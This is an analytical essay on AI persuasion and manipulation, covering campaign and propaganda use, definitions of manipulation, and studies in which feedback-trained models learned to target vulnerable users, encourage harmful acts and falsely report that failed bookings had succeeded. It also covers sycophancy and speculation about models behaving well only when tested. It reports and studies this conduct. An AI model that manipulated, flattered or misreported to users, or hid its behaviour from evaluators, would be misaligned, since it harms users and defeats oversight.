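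Other industry figures vary. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says that more than 3 million texts led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per hundred texts. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), he said that 5 to 10% of people reply, and that 10 to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. Part of the gap may come from measuring the first rate per text and the second per person, since a campaign can text the same person several times. These are also a vendor's claims about its own product.

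The low reply rates are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI is. A Republican strategist told KERA News that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. Most recipients therefore never encountered the chatbot, so no improvement in the model could have persuaded them. This supports the argument about attention rather well.

People may also leave when they learn that they are talking to a machine. In 2024 an Ohio congressional candidate tried an AI phone service that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. According to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*, nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, however, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI. Sceptics would point out that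 the participants had already agreed to stay for the conversation.

### Why the election result settles little

Tadepalli finds the election results the most compelling evidence. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds, the party that used them most should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

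Polling error is a poor test of persuasion. An advertisement that wins someone over in September changes their answer to a poll in October, so its effect may never appear as a polling error. Polls also go wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, for example because one party's supporters are less willing to answer them.

Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) describes voters worried about prices and a president with low approval, both of which would hurt Republicans whatever their advertisements looked like. Republicans might have lost by more without the AI. They also outspent Democrats on Senate advertising of all kinds, by $267 million to $196 million between 28 September and 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Losing after spending more doesn't prove that AI advertisements don't work, just as it doesn't prove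 that advertisements in general don't work.

Any effect may also have been too small to see. Chen and colleagues' cautious estimate for an online advertisement was 0.05 percentage points, an effect too small to detect with a four-point polling error. To measure it, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters receive its AI messages and then compare everyone it contacted, including those who never replied, with everyone it left alone. The results are evidence against the enormous, one-sided effect of AI messaging that some people feared, but because an election has no such control group, they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

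### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda can use AI without worrying about disclaimers or annoying voters. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere that used ChatGPT for this purpose. Even so, none of the five operations in the first report had gained traction with real audiences, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli points out that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

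This fits the argument about attention well, since these groups could produce plenty of fluent text but few people read it. But the reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. The Breakout Scale also measures how far posts spread, not whether the few people who read them believed them.

Tadepalli adds that hundreds of fake accounts have argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and he doubts that such posts have changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but people often forget where they got an opinion. A reader who thought the account belonged to a real person would also have no reason to report that AI had influenced them.

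### The Reddit experiment

One experiment seems to show AI persuading people outside the lab. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some tailored to the poster's age, gender and politics, which a model guessed from their earlier posts. In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers reported that the accounts earned deltas at roughly three to six times the rate of human commenters.

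A delta is a public acknowledgement that a comment changed the poster's view, perhaps only on a detail. The researchers didn't measure posters' beliefs before and after, or survey them later to see whether the change lasted. The comparison with humans also wasn't randomised. Human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so many of the replies the accounts outperformed may have been hasty. Some accounts also falsely claimed to be people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and these invented life stories may have won deltas that the arguments alone would not have.

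The setting also makes this evidence a weaker reply to the sceptics, because people on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds and they read the answers. The accounts had to compete with other commenters, but they never had to interest someone who didn't want to hear an argument.

The study drew condemnation when the moderators made it public in April 2025. The posters hadn't consented to an experiment, the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and the accounts had lied to people about traumatic subjects. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the draft never went through peer review.

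### The attention an assistant already has

Campaign texts, propaganda accounts and Trojan horses all come from strangers who want something. With an assistant, the user starts the conversation, usually to get an answer. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the users of such tools a "captive audience".

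Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation on Meta, of which $3.63 went on finding someone to talk to. A company that biased an assistant people already use would pay only the remaining 5 cents, and if the 5-percentage-point effect held, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $1. That is not a forecast, because nobody has shown that bias hidden in ordinary answers persuades as well as an open argument. But the cost argument applies mainly to outsiders who have to buy attention, and hardly at all to whoever controls the assistant.

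The failure of campaign messages doesn't test the argument about trusted assistants, which starts with a user who is already listening. Some of the people behind the evidence recognise this. In Wilkins's *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, Rand warns that AI companies could change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale". Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but their experiments covered only a single conversation. Tadepalli limits his claim to direct political and social media persuasion, and notes that an AI system in control of a platform could manipulate its recommendations.

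Prior beliefs are a more lasting obstacle. If an assistant praised one presidential candidate, its user would still weigh that praise against everything they had heard about both. But the woman with the car loan has no settled view about five-year loans, and no one is campaigning to persuade her to take a three-year loan instead. People are often in the same position when they ask about pensions or medical tests. Even then, having a user's attention only gives the assistant an opportunity to influence them. In the one field experiment that hid steering in people's everyday use of an assistant, eight weeks of steering had little effect.

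## Whether manipulation requires intent or long-term goals

Suppose the assistant tells the woman with the car loan about the low monthly payment but leaves out the totals, and she takes the five-year loan thinking it is cheaper. Nobody wanted this. The lender pays no commission, and the developer would be embarrassed to learn of it. But during training, users rated short, reassuring replies about money higher than replies full of figures, so reassuring replies became more common. Has the assistant manipulated her?

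The disagreement is partly about what "manipulation" means, because some philosophers think it requires certain intentions. A more practical question is whether a system that plans nothing beyond its next reply would still behave like a manipulator, and experiments can help answer it. If it would, people who worry about AI manipulation don't need to show that AI systems scheme.

### Intent, recklessness and indifference

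The philosopher Robert Noggle's influential 1996 account of manipulation requires intent. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that, on this account, a manipulator intentionally moves someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal for that person. Similarly, a liar says something they believe is false, even if it turns out to be true.

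Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely thinks other people ought to feel racial fear doesn't manipulate them by stirring it up. Werner thinks this lets sincerity excuse too much. He imagines Egon, who believes that the ideal state of everyone else is whatever serves Egon. On Noggle's account, Egon can deceive and frighten people without manipulating them, because he never moves them away from what he considers their ideal. The account is even harder to apply to a language model, since nobody knows whether it has views about what is ideal for its users.

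The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes weaker requirements. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for a person to aim at getting someone to do what they want while being reckless about how they do it, even if they aren't aware of that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by sending them extravagant presents. This seems manipulative even though Joan never consciously set out to make anyone feel guilty. Small children also seem able to manipulate their parents without complicated intentions, which is a difficulty for accounts that require such intentions.

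Joan and the children still have motives, which software may lack. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries out versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. It could easily end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, or that it manipulates in a looser sense. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing when algorithms select posts and advertisements, and that manipulation is therefore the wrong way to analyse the problem.

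*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) changes the account of manipulation instead. On Klenk's "indifference view", a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works, not because it shows the other person reasons. He discusses a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks the arguments will win the election. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters even if her arguments are good, since she would have used anything else that worked.

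Klenk's earlier *(Online) Manipulation* required the manipulator to aim at an effect on someone, but the 2024 version requires only a function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, even if no individual designer intended that. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects videos without regard to whether they give anyone a good reason to watch.

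On the indifference view, the assistant probably did manipulate the woman with the loan. Training favoured the reassuring reply because people liked it, regardless of whether it showed her any reason to prefer one loan to the other. But an excellent reply that gives full totals also seems to count as manipulative on this view if training favoured such replies only because users happened to like figures. Klenk recognises the danger of classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly, and says that how to apply the view in practice remains an open problem.

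He suggests comparing the means someone chose with the means they would have chosen to reveal reasons. In the loan example, the two replies differ because one leaves out the totals. For a question about how long to boil an egg, they are probably identical. An auditor could investigate only the cases where the replies differ, which would make the test usable. The test is useful for finding harmful replies, but it also wouldn't count Klenk's politician as manipulative, so it doesn't quite capture his definition.

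### Incentives and intent in a machine

Carroll and colleagues describe notions of manipulation along four axes rather than choosing a single definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system can score high on some axes and low on others, as in the loan example. Training gave the system an incentive to reassure her, she didn't know about that incentive, and the reply cost her money, but the system may not have intended to manipulate her.

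A system has an incentive to do something when doing it would increase its reward in training. The paper finds such incentives by drawing a causal diagram. In the loan case, the assistant's reply affects how the woman feels, which affects her rating. Because a path from the reply to the reward runs through her feelings, the system has an incentive to influence them. It may never act on this incentive, perhaps because it had too little training data or isn't capable enough. A model can also manipulate without this incentive, by imitating manipulative people in the novels and web pages it learned from.

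In the paper's sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. Under one definition the paper discusses, a system intends an action, roughly, if it had alternatives and none of them was better according to its own model of the world and its own objective. To apply this definition, researchers would have to identify that model and objective inside a neural network, and they can't yet do so reliably.

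Another approach is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose an assistant has instructions to maximise its lender's commission, and it recommends five-year loans. A tester could move the commission to three-year loans and ask the same questions. If the assistant switches to recommending three-year loans, the commission was driving its advice. If it still recommends five-year loans, it may just be doing so out of habit.

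Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. Nobody can yet measure whether a system meets a definition that requires intent. But a definition without intent may cover accidents, because systems in training try some replies more or less at random, and one of these could mislead someone. Financial regulators also differ on whether to require intent, with the United States requiring it for market manipulation and the United Kingdom not.

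Harm is also difficult to measure because the fair comparison, as in the persuasion experiments, is with how users would have changed without the system. For a news recommender, evaluators would have to decide whether "without the system" means random articles, a competitor's product or no product at all.

The risk depends more on how reliably a system manipulates people than on what we call the behavior. A manipulative reply that appears by chance once in a million conversations is a minor fault, but one that appears whenever a lonely person asks for advice is dangerous, whether or not anything in the system counts as intent.

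### Three routes to the same reply

An assistant could come to omit the loan totals in at least three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Route | Why the assistant omits the totals | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from a deployer | The system prompt tells it to favour five-year loans | Deleting the instruction |
| Reward for the immediate reply | Users rated reassuring replies highly in training | Retraining it with ratings that penalise the omission |
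| Long-term goal | The omission helps to bring about something the system is working towards, such as her continued dependence on it | Removing the goal, since otherwise the system may find another method |

When a deployer instructs an assistant to steer users covertly, the deployer supplies the motive. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during ordinary advice conversations, at least in the short term.

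Only the long-term goal requires the system to choose its replies to achieve something after the conversation ends. The routes can also combine. For example, a deployer could instruct a model to keep customers subscribed for a year, and the model might then plan how to do so.

### When training rewards a system for changing its users

A system that predicts which articles people will click on can improve its accuracy by learning more about its readers or by making them more predictable, for instance by showing them one kind of article until they want nothing else. Its designers want only the first, but a measure of accuracy rewards both. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a system learns to change its users.

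An incentive to change users can be present even when the training method doesn't let the system respond to it. The incentive is present if changing users would improve the system's score. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, typically because training never connects an action with its later benefit. Training reveals the incentive if a sufficiently capable learner would learn to change users. Even then, a particular learner may not do so, either because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another behaviour scores higher.

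Their clearest test is a game that a simple program plays against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the program's score in the next round by a whole point.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

A program that always defects averages −½ a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained programs to maximize only their score in the current round. Such a program should defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

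Then they added an outer loop that trained many programs side by side and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Now the programs often learned to cooperate, which looked far-sighted, although no individual program had started to look ahead. A program that tended to cooperate had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its score benefited from that earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared programs, and the outer loop copied it.

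Even without an outer loop, one common learning method cooperated persistently in three runs out of five because it wrongly attributed the benefit of its previous move to its current one. Setting a program to optimize only for immediate benefit evidently does not guarantee that it will act that way.

The researchers also built a simulated news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and moved the mix of readers further from its starting point. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, apparently because weaker ones weren't capable of producing it.

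Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each program's actions went to another program, largely fixed the problem in the simple games but didn't work well in the news simulation.

These systems were tiny, and the researchers built the news simulation so that articles would change readers. We can't use it to estimate how much a real recommender changes anyone. But the point about selection also applies to assistants. A company might test five versions of its assistant for a month and keep the one whose users cancel least. Each version may have learned only to write a well-rated next reply, but the company would have selected for whatever kept people subscribed, which could be usefulness or dependence. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about the repeated retraining and tuning of recommender systems.

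### Why rewarding single replies can favour targeting

A system can learn to manipulate people without an outer loop if manipulation is rewarded immediately. Ratings may discourage this, because most people dislike being manipulated when they notice, but a reply that most people dislike can still be the one a few people rate highest.

Take some invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. An honest reply earns 0.60 from everyone. A manipulative reply earns 0.90 from the 2% of users who are vulnerable to it and 0.30 from the rest. The averages are

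honest with everyone: 0.600

manipulative with everyone: (0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.30) = 0.312

manipulative only with vulnerable users: (0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.60) = 0.606

Training on these ratings would strongly discourage manipulating every user, but manipulating only the vulnerable ones would score best. To do this, the system only needs to give each user the reply that user will rate highest, without considering the future.

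With a vulnerable user, the manipulative reply earns 0.30 more than the honest one, so the model gets a large training signal toward manipulation whenever such a user appears. The average advantage is only 0.006, which a company watching its average rating might well miss.

The system also has to recognise who is vulnerable. If it thinks a user is vulnerable with probability p, the manipulative reply pays when

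0.90p + 0.30(1 − p) > 0.60, which means p > 0.5.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users are vulnerable, and that 180 of them say that nobody else understands them. If 1% of the other 9,800 users (98 people) also say this, then 65% of the people who say it (180 of 278) are vulnerable, and the model does better by manipulating everyone who says it than by being honest. If 5% of the others say it (490 people), only 27% are vulnerable, and the model does better by being honest. A model that reads people more accurately, or remembers more about them, can therefore have an incentive to manipulate that a cruder model lacks.

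The conclusion depends on when people give their ratings. The woman with the loan might rate the reassuring reply 0.90 tonight and 0.10 once she has added up the payments. Training on the later rating would favor the honest reply for her too, but companies usually collect the earlier one.

### The experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models really learn this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well in their tests. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, in place of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a real person. The researchers used the best- and worst-rated conversations to train Llama to produce more of what users liked and less of what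 they disliked. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

The model trained in four kinds of conversation, each of one or two exchanges.

- In therapy-like conversations, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them, sometimes with advice on how to do it.
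- In booking conversations, the model tried to book something like a flight, but the booking software always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and simulated users went ahead much more often.
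- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method had no special way to search for manipulative replies. It reinforced whichever of the model's own replies did best, and small differences between harmless-looking replies were apparently enough to start the behaviour.

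It is implausible that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made most users reward good advice. The rest were "gameable", meaning that they might give harmful replies a good rating. Background descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The same trained model gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions were almost identical apart from these traits. The model also targeted gameable users when the descriptions didn't say that they were gullible, so it could learn from other clues.

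### What the attempted fixes did

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. The model's scores on standard safety tests did improve, which could have reassured a developer who relied on them.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. In the toy case, a subtle manipulative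 reply that gets past the filter and earns 0.70 still beats an honest reply that earns 0.60.

In the therapy and political settings, filtering failed in a different way. The filter recognised and removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected few problems in the trained models. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This is probably because nothing in the test questions marked the person asking as gullible. A developer could look for the problem in conversations like those used in training, but an outside auditor usually can't see the training conversations.

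The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own well-being, and sometimes it reasoned that deceiving the user would benefit them. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model produced the reply. If we took it at face value, the model would not count as manipulative on Noggle's account, because it would sincerely believe that it was moving the user towards an ideal state. This seems to me a good reason not to make intent a condition for calling a system's behaviour manipulative, since training that rewards bad advice can also teach the model to defend it in terms that sound sincere.

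### What simulation leaves open

The experiment showed that training can teach a model to target users who reward manipulation, if it can identify them. It didn't measure how many real people would reward manipulation. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users easy to exploit, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. The background descriptions also gave the model a short summary of each user's personality, whereas a real user's vulnerability may show only in scattered remarks.

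The researchers reply that the simulated users needn't be typical, because a small minority is enough for targeting. This is a fair point about whether such users exist, but it doesn't show whether a model could learn to find them in real conversations. Commercial training also uses many other sources of reward, which might outweigh a small gain from a few users. Model size doesn't seem to explain the result, as Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model, developed similar behaviour.

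Around the same time, Wen and colleagues found that training on human judgements could teach models to mislead the judges about whether answers to factual and coding questions were right. The judges were real people, though the stakes were lower. They were also paid evaluators, who are harder to target than users because the model normally knows nothing about them.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

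On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to increase sycophancy, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

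OpenAI had seen nothing alarming in its usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

This case resembles the simulated experiment in several ways, including the thumbs-up reward and the reassuring test scores. It is good evidence that rewarding immediate approval can make a widely used assistant worse in ways its developer doesn't want, even without a long-term goal. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. The more worrying result in the simulation was that the model singled out vulnerable users. OpenAI's account gives no evidence that the new version did this, and it seems to have flattered people in general. A flattering reply can also be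 bad for someone without changing what they do, so how much sycophancy affects users is a separate question.

The episode was partly reassuring, since users noticed the flattery almost immediately and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, far fewer people would have complained, and most people who tried to reproduce the flattery would have seen a sensible assistant.

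### What long-term goals would add

If reward for single replies can produce manipulation, long-term goals aren't necessary for it. They could still make it considerably more dangerous.

Long-term goals would add patience. In Krueger and colleagues' game, cooperating loses a player half a point now and gains a whole point later. Earning someone's trust often works the same way. The politician's assistant gave an unwelcome warning about an infrastructure bill, which earned trust only when the politician saw that it had been right. A system trained purely on immediate ratings would have no reason to give that warning if the politician preferred good news. A system with a long-term goal might accept mildly annoying its users for months to have their trust when it mattered. A short-sighted system can also exploit trust, but only trust that it happened to earn by being useful.

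Long-term goals would also let a system coordinate its actions across separate conversations. A learned habit repeats the same behaviour in each conversation, whereas a system with a plan could mention the adviser's absences to the chief of staff in March and question the adviser's judgement to the politician in April, so that the two appear to confirm each other's doubts. This requires either shared memory or copies of the model that independently arrive at the same plan. A deployer could produce similar coordination by putting one instruction in every conversation, but then a human would have done the planning.

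The most serious risk that a long-term goal adds is concealment. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the models that learned to exploit certain users passed standard tests because the tests included no such users, not because the models hid their behavior. Adding those users would probably have exposed it. A system protecting a long-term goal might treat even those users well when it detected signs of a test, then go back to exploiting people afterwards. It could also adapt to later improvements in the tests.

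There is little evidence that training on ratings produces this sort of long-range manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, and the failure of a 2024 technique on a small model offers little reassurance. Still, the best experimental evidence for manipulation learned from user feedback concerns very short conversations.

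### Do models steer users towards ends of their own?

The worry about long-term goals also assumes that the goal is the system's own. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had tried to pressure real people, but the agents chose this as a way to complete tasks that someone else had given them.

A small test in 2026 looked for self-interest more directly. It adapted Kowal and colleagues' method for counting persuasion attempts and asked GPT-4o for its opinion on 20 decisions about AI safety research, such as whether to withhold a model's capability scores. Half the decisions were relatively harmless and half were dangerous. A judge model counted how often GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated user to choose the option that favoured AI over safety. The test had four versions. Two were presented to GPT-4o as a persuasion study or a safety benchmark. The other two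 resembled real use, and in one of these its answer would supposedly influence EU regulation.

GPT-4o made at least one such attempt in every version. It made more attempts in the versions that resembled evaluations, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). The person running the test had expected more attempts when the model thought its advice was real, since a system hiding its aims should behave better while someone is evaluating it.

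This is weak evidence of self-interest. The test had few questions and was run only once. It also asked the model to pick a side and give its reasons, so the model was following instructions when it argued for an option. Those instructions had slots for which direction to argue in and how persuasive to be. Someone with no stake in AI could reasonably prefer some of the options that counted as pro-AI, such as doing an exploratory analysis first. GPT-4o played the persuader, the user and the judge, so a mistake in how it understood the scenarios could affect all three roles. It was also an old model by 2026, so the result is a poor guide to whether newer models show self-interest.

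The reversed result doesn't show that the model is honest in real use either. The author guesses that the model treated an obvious evaluation as a game with no consequences. The result may also be a fluke, since it comes from a single run of 20 questions.

A better test would keep the decision the same and change only who benefits. One user might ask Claude whether to cancel Claude and move to a rival at the same price. Another might ask whether to move from the rival to Claude, with the facts about the two products swapped. If the model consistently recommended the option that left the user with Claude, that would be evidence of bias towards its own product. The tester would then have to find out whether the bias came from an instruction, from what training had rewarded, or from an aim that the model pursued across other conversations, because a preference shown in one conversation could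 come from any of the three.

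## How current models compare with human persuaders

Until recently, AI and human persuaders seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven papers that compared the two directly, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. It converted each result to Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The average was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 is half a point.

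This average combines very different comparisons. The AI was compared with a crowd worker writing for a bonus in one paper and with a campaign video in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which supplied almost half of the participants. The oldest model was GPT-3 and the newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for papers ended in May 2025. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation.

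Models are probably more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message on the same issues. Hölbling and colleagues also found a large advantage for conversation when they analysed format, topic and model together. But their analysis deserves little weight, because it fitted five factors to 12 results and rated GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4.

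*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave an early sign that AI models can be more persuasive than people. Participants took a ten-question quiz while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, argued for one of the two possible answers to each question, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed them. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Some quiz takers would have picked the wrong answer without any persuasion, so Claude didn't cause all of that 45.7%. The human persuaders were ordinary paid participants with no particular skill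 at persuasion.

### The contest with expert humans

In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for stronger human persuaders to compare with AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral control AI. Three of the four experiments concerned ten UK policies. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

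| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Pay | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median), a week's notice of the issues | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
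| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition, 8 hours of paid research | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the policies by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The AI beat them by 4.6 points when its results were averaged over three experiments, and by 6.0 points in the experiment the debaters took part in.

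AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, because an average could hide a few unusually persuasive people. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. But most of these people had only ten or twenty conversations, and the statistical method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if every human had been as persuasive as the AI. A rare person might still be more persuasive than these models, but the data contain no evidence of one.

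### Voters and presidential candidates

Presidential candidates are a harder test, because few people have firm views on all ten of those policies. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the election experiments that Rand worked on in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the main results. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

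These experiments did not include human persuaders. Waldron reports that the Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but the chatbot and the advertisements were tested in different studies, with different elections and participants.

The American scale ran from complete support for Harris to complete support for Trump, so a Trump supporter could move from 100 to 96 without coming any closer to voting differently. One of *Nature*'s referees raised this problem, and another complained that the researchers had tested dozens of outcomes without correcting for false positives. The second criticism mostly affects secondary findings, such as differences between policy topics, and the same referee considered the immediate effect clear. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have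 put them on guard, which would make the results more impressive, but the experiment differs from a situation in which an assistant hides its aim.

### Why the AI won

The most visible difference between the AI and the debaters was how much they wrote. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap, first by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had changed minds, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

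The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed by instructing the models to write about 51 words per message and delaying each reply by about 92 seconds. Under these limits, the AI had no measurable advantage over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI. Similar limits may explain much of the earlier parity. In most of the older comparisons, participants read one text of fewer than 500 words, which gave the AI little chance to write more than a human would.

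The handicap changed both length and speed, so it can't show which mattered. The researchers' explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, each with a different type of persuader or a different model, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 predicted the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

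Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. The slowed AI scored about 12 points lower than the unrestricted AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much participants learned, but only about 7 points lower on how understood they felt.

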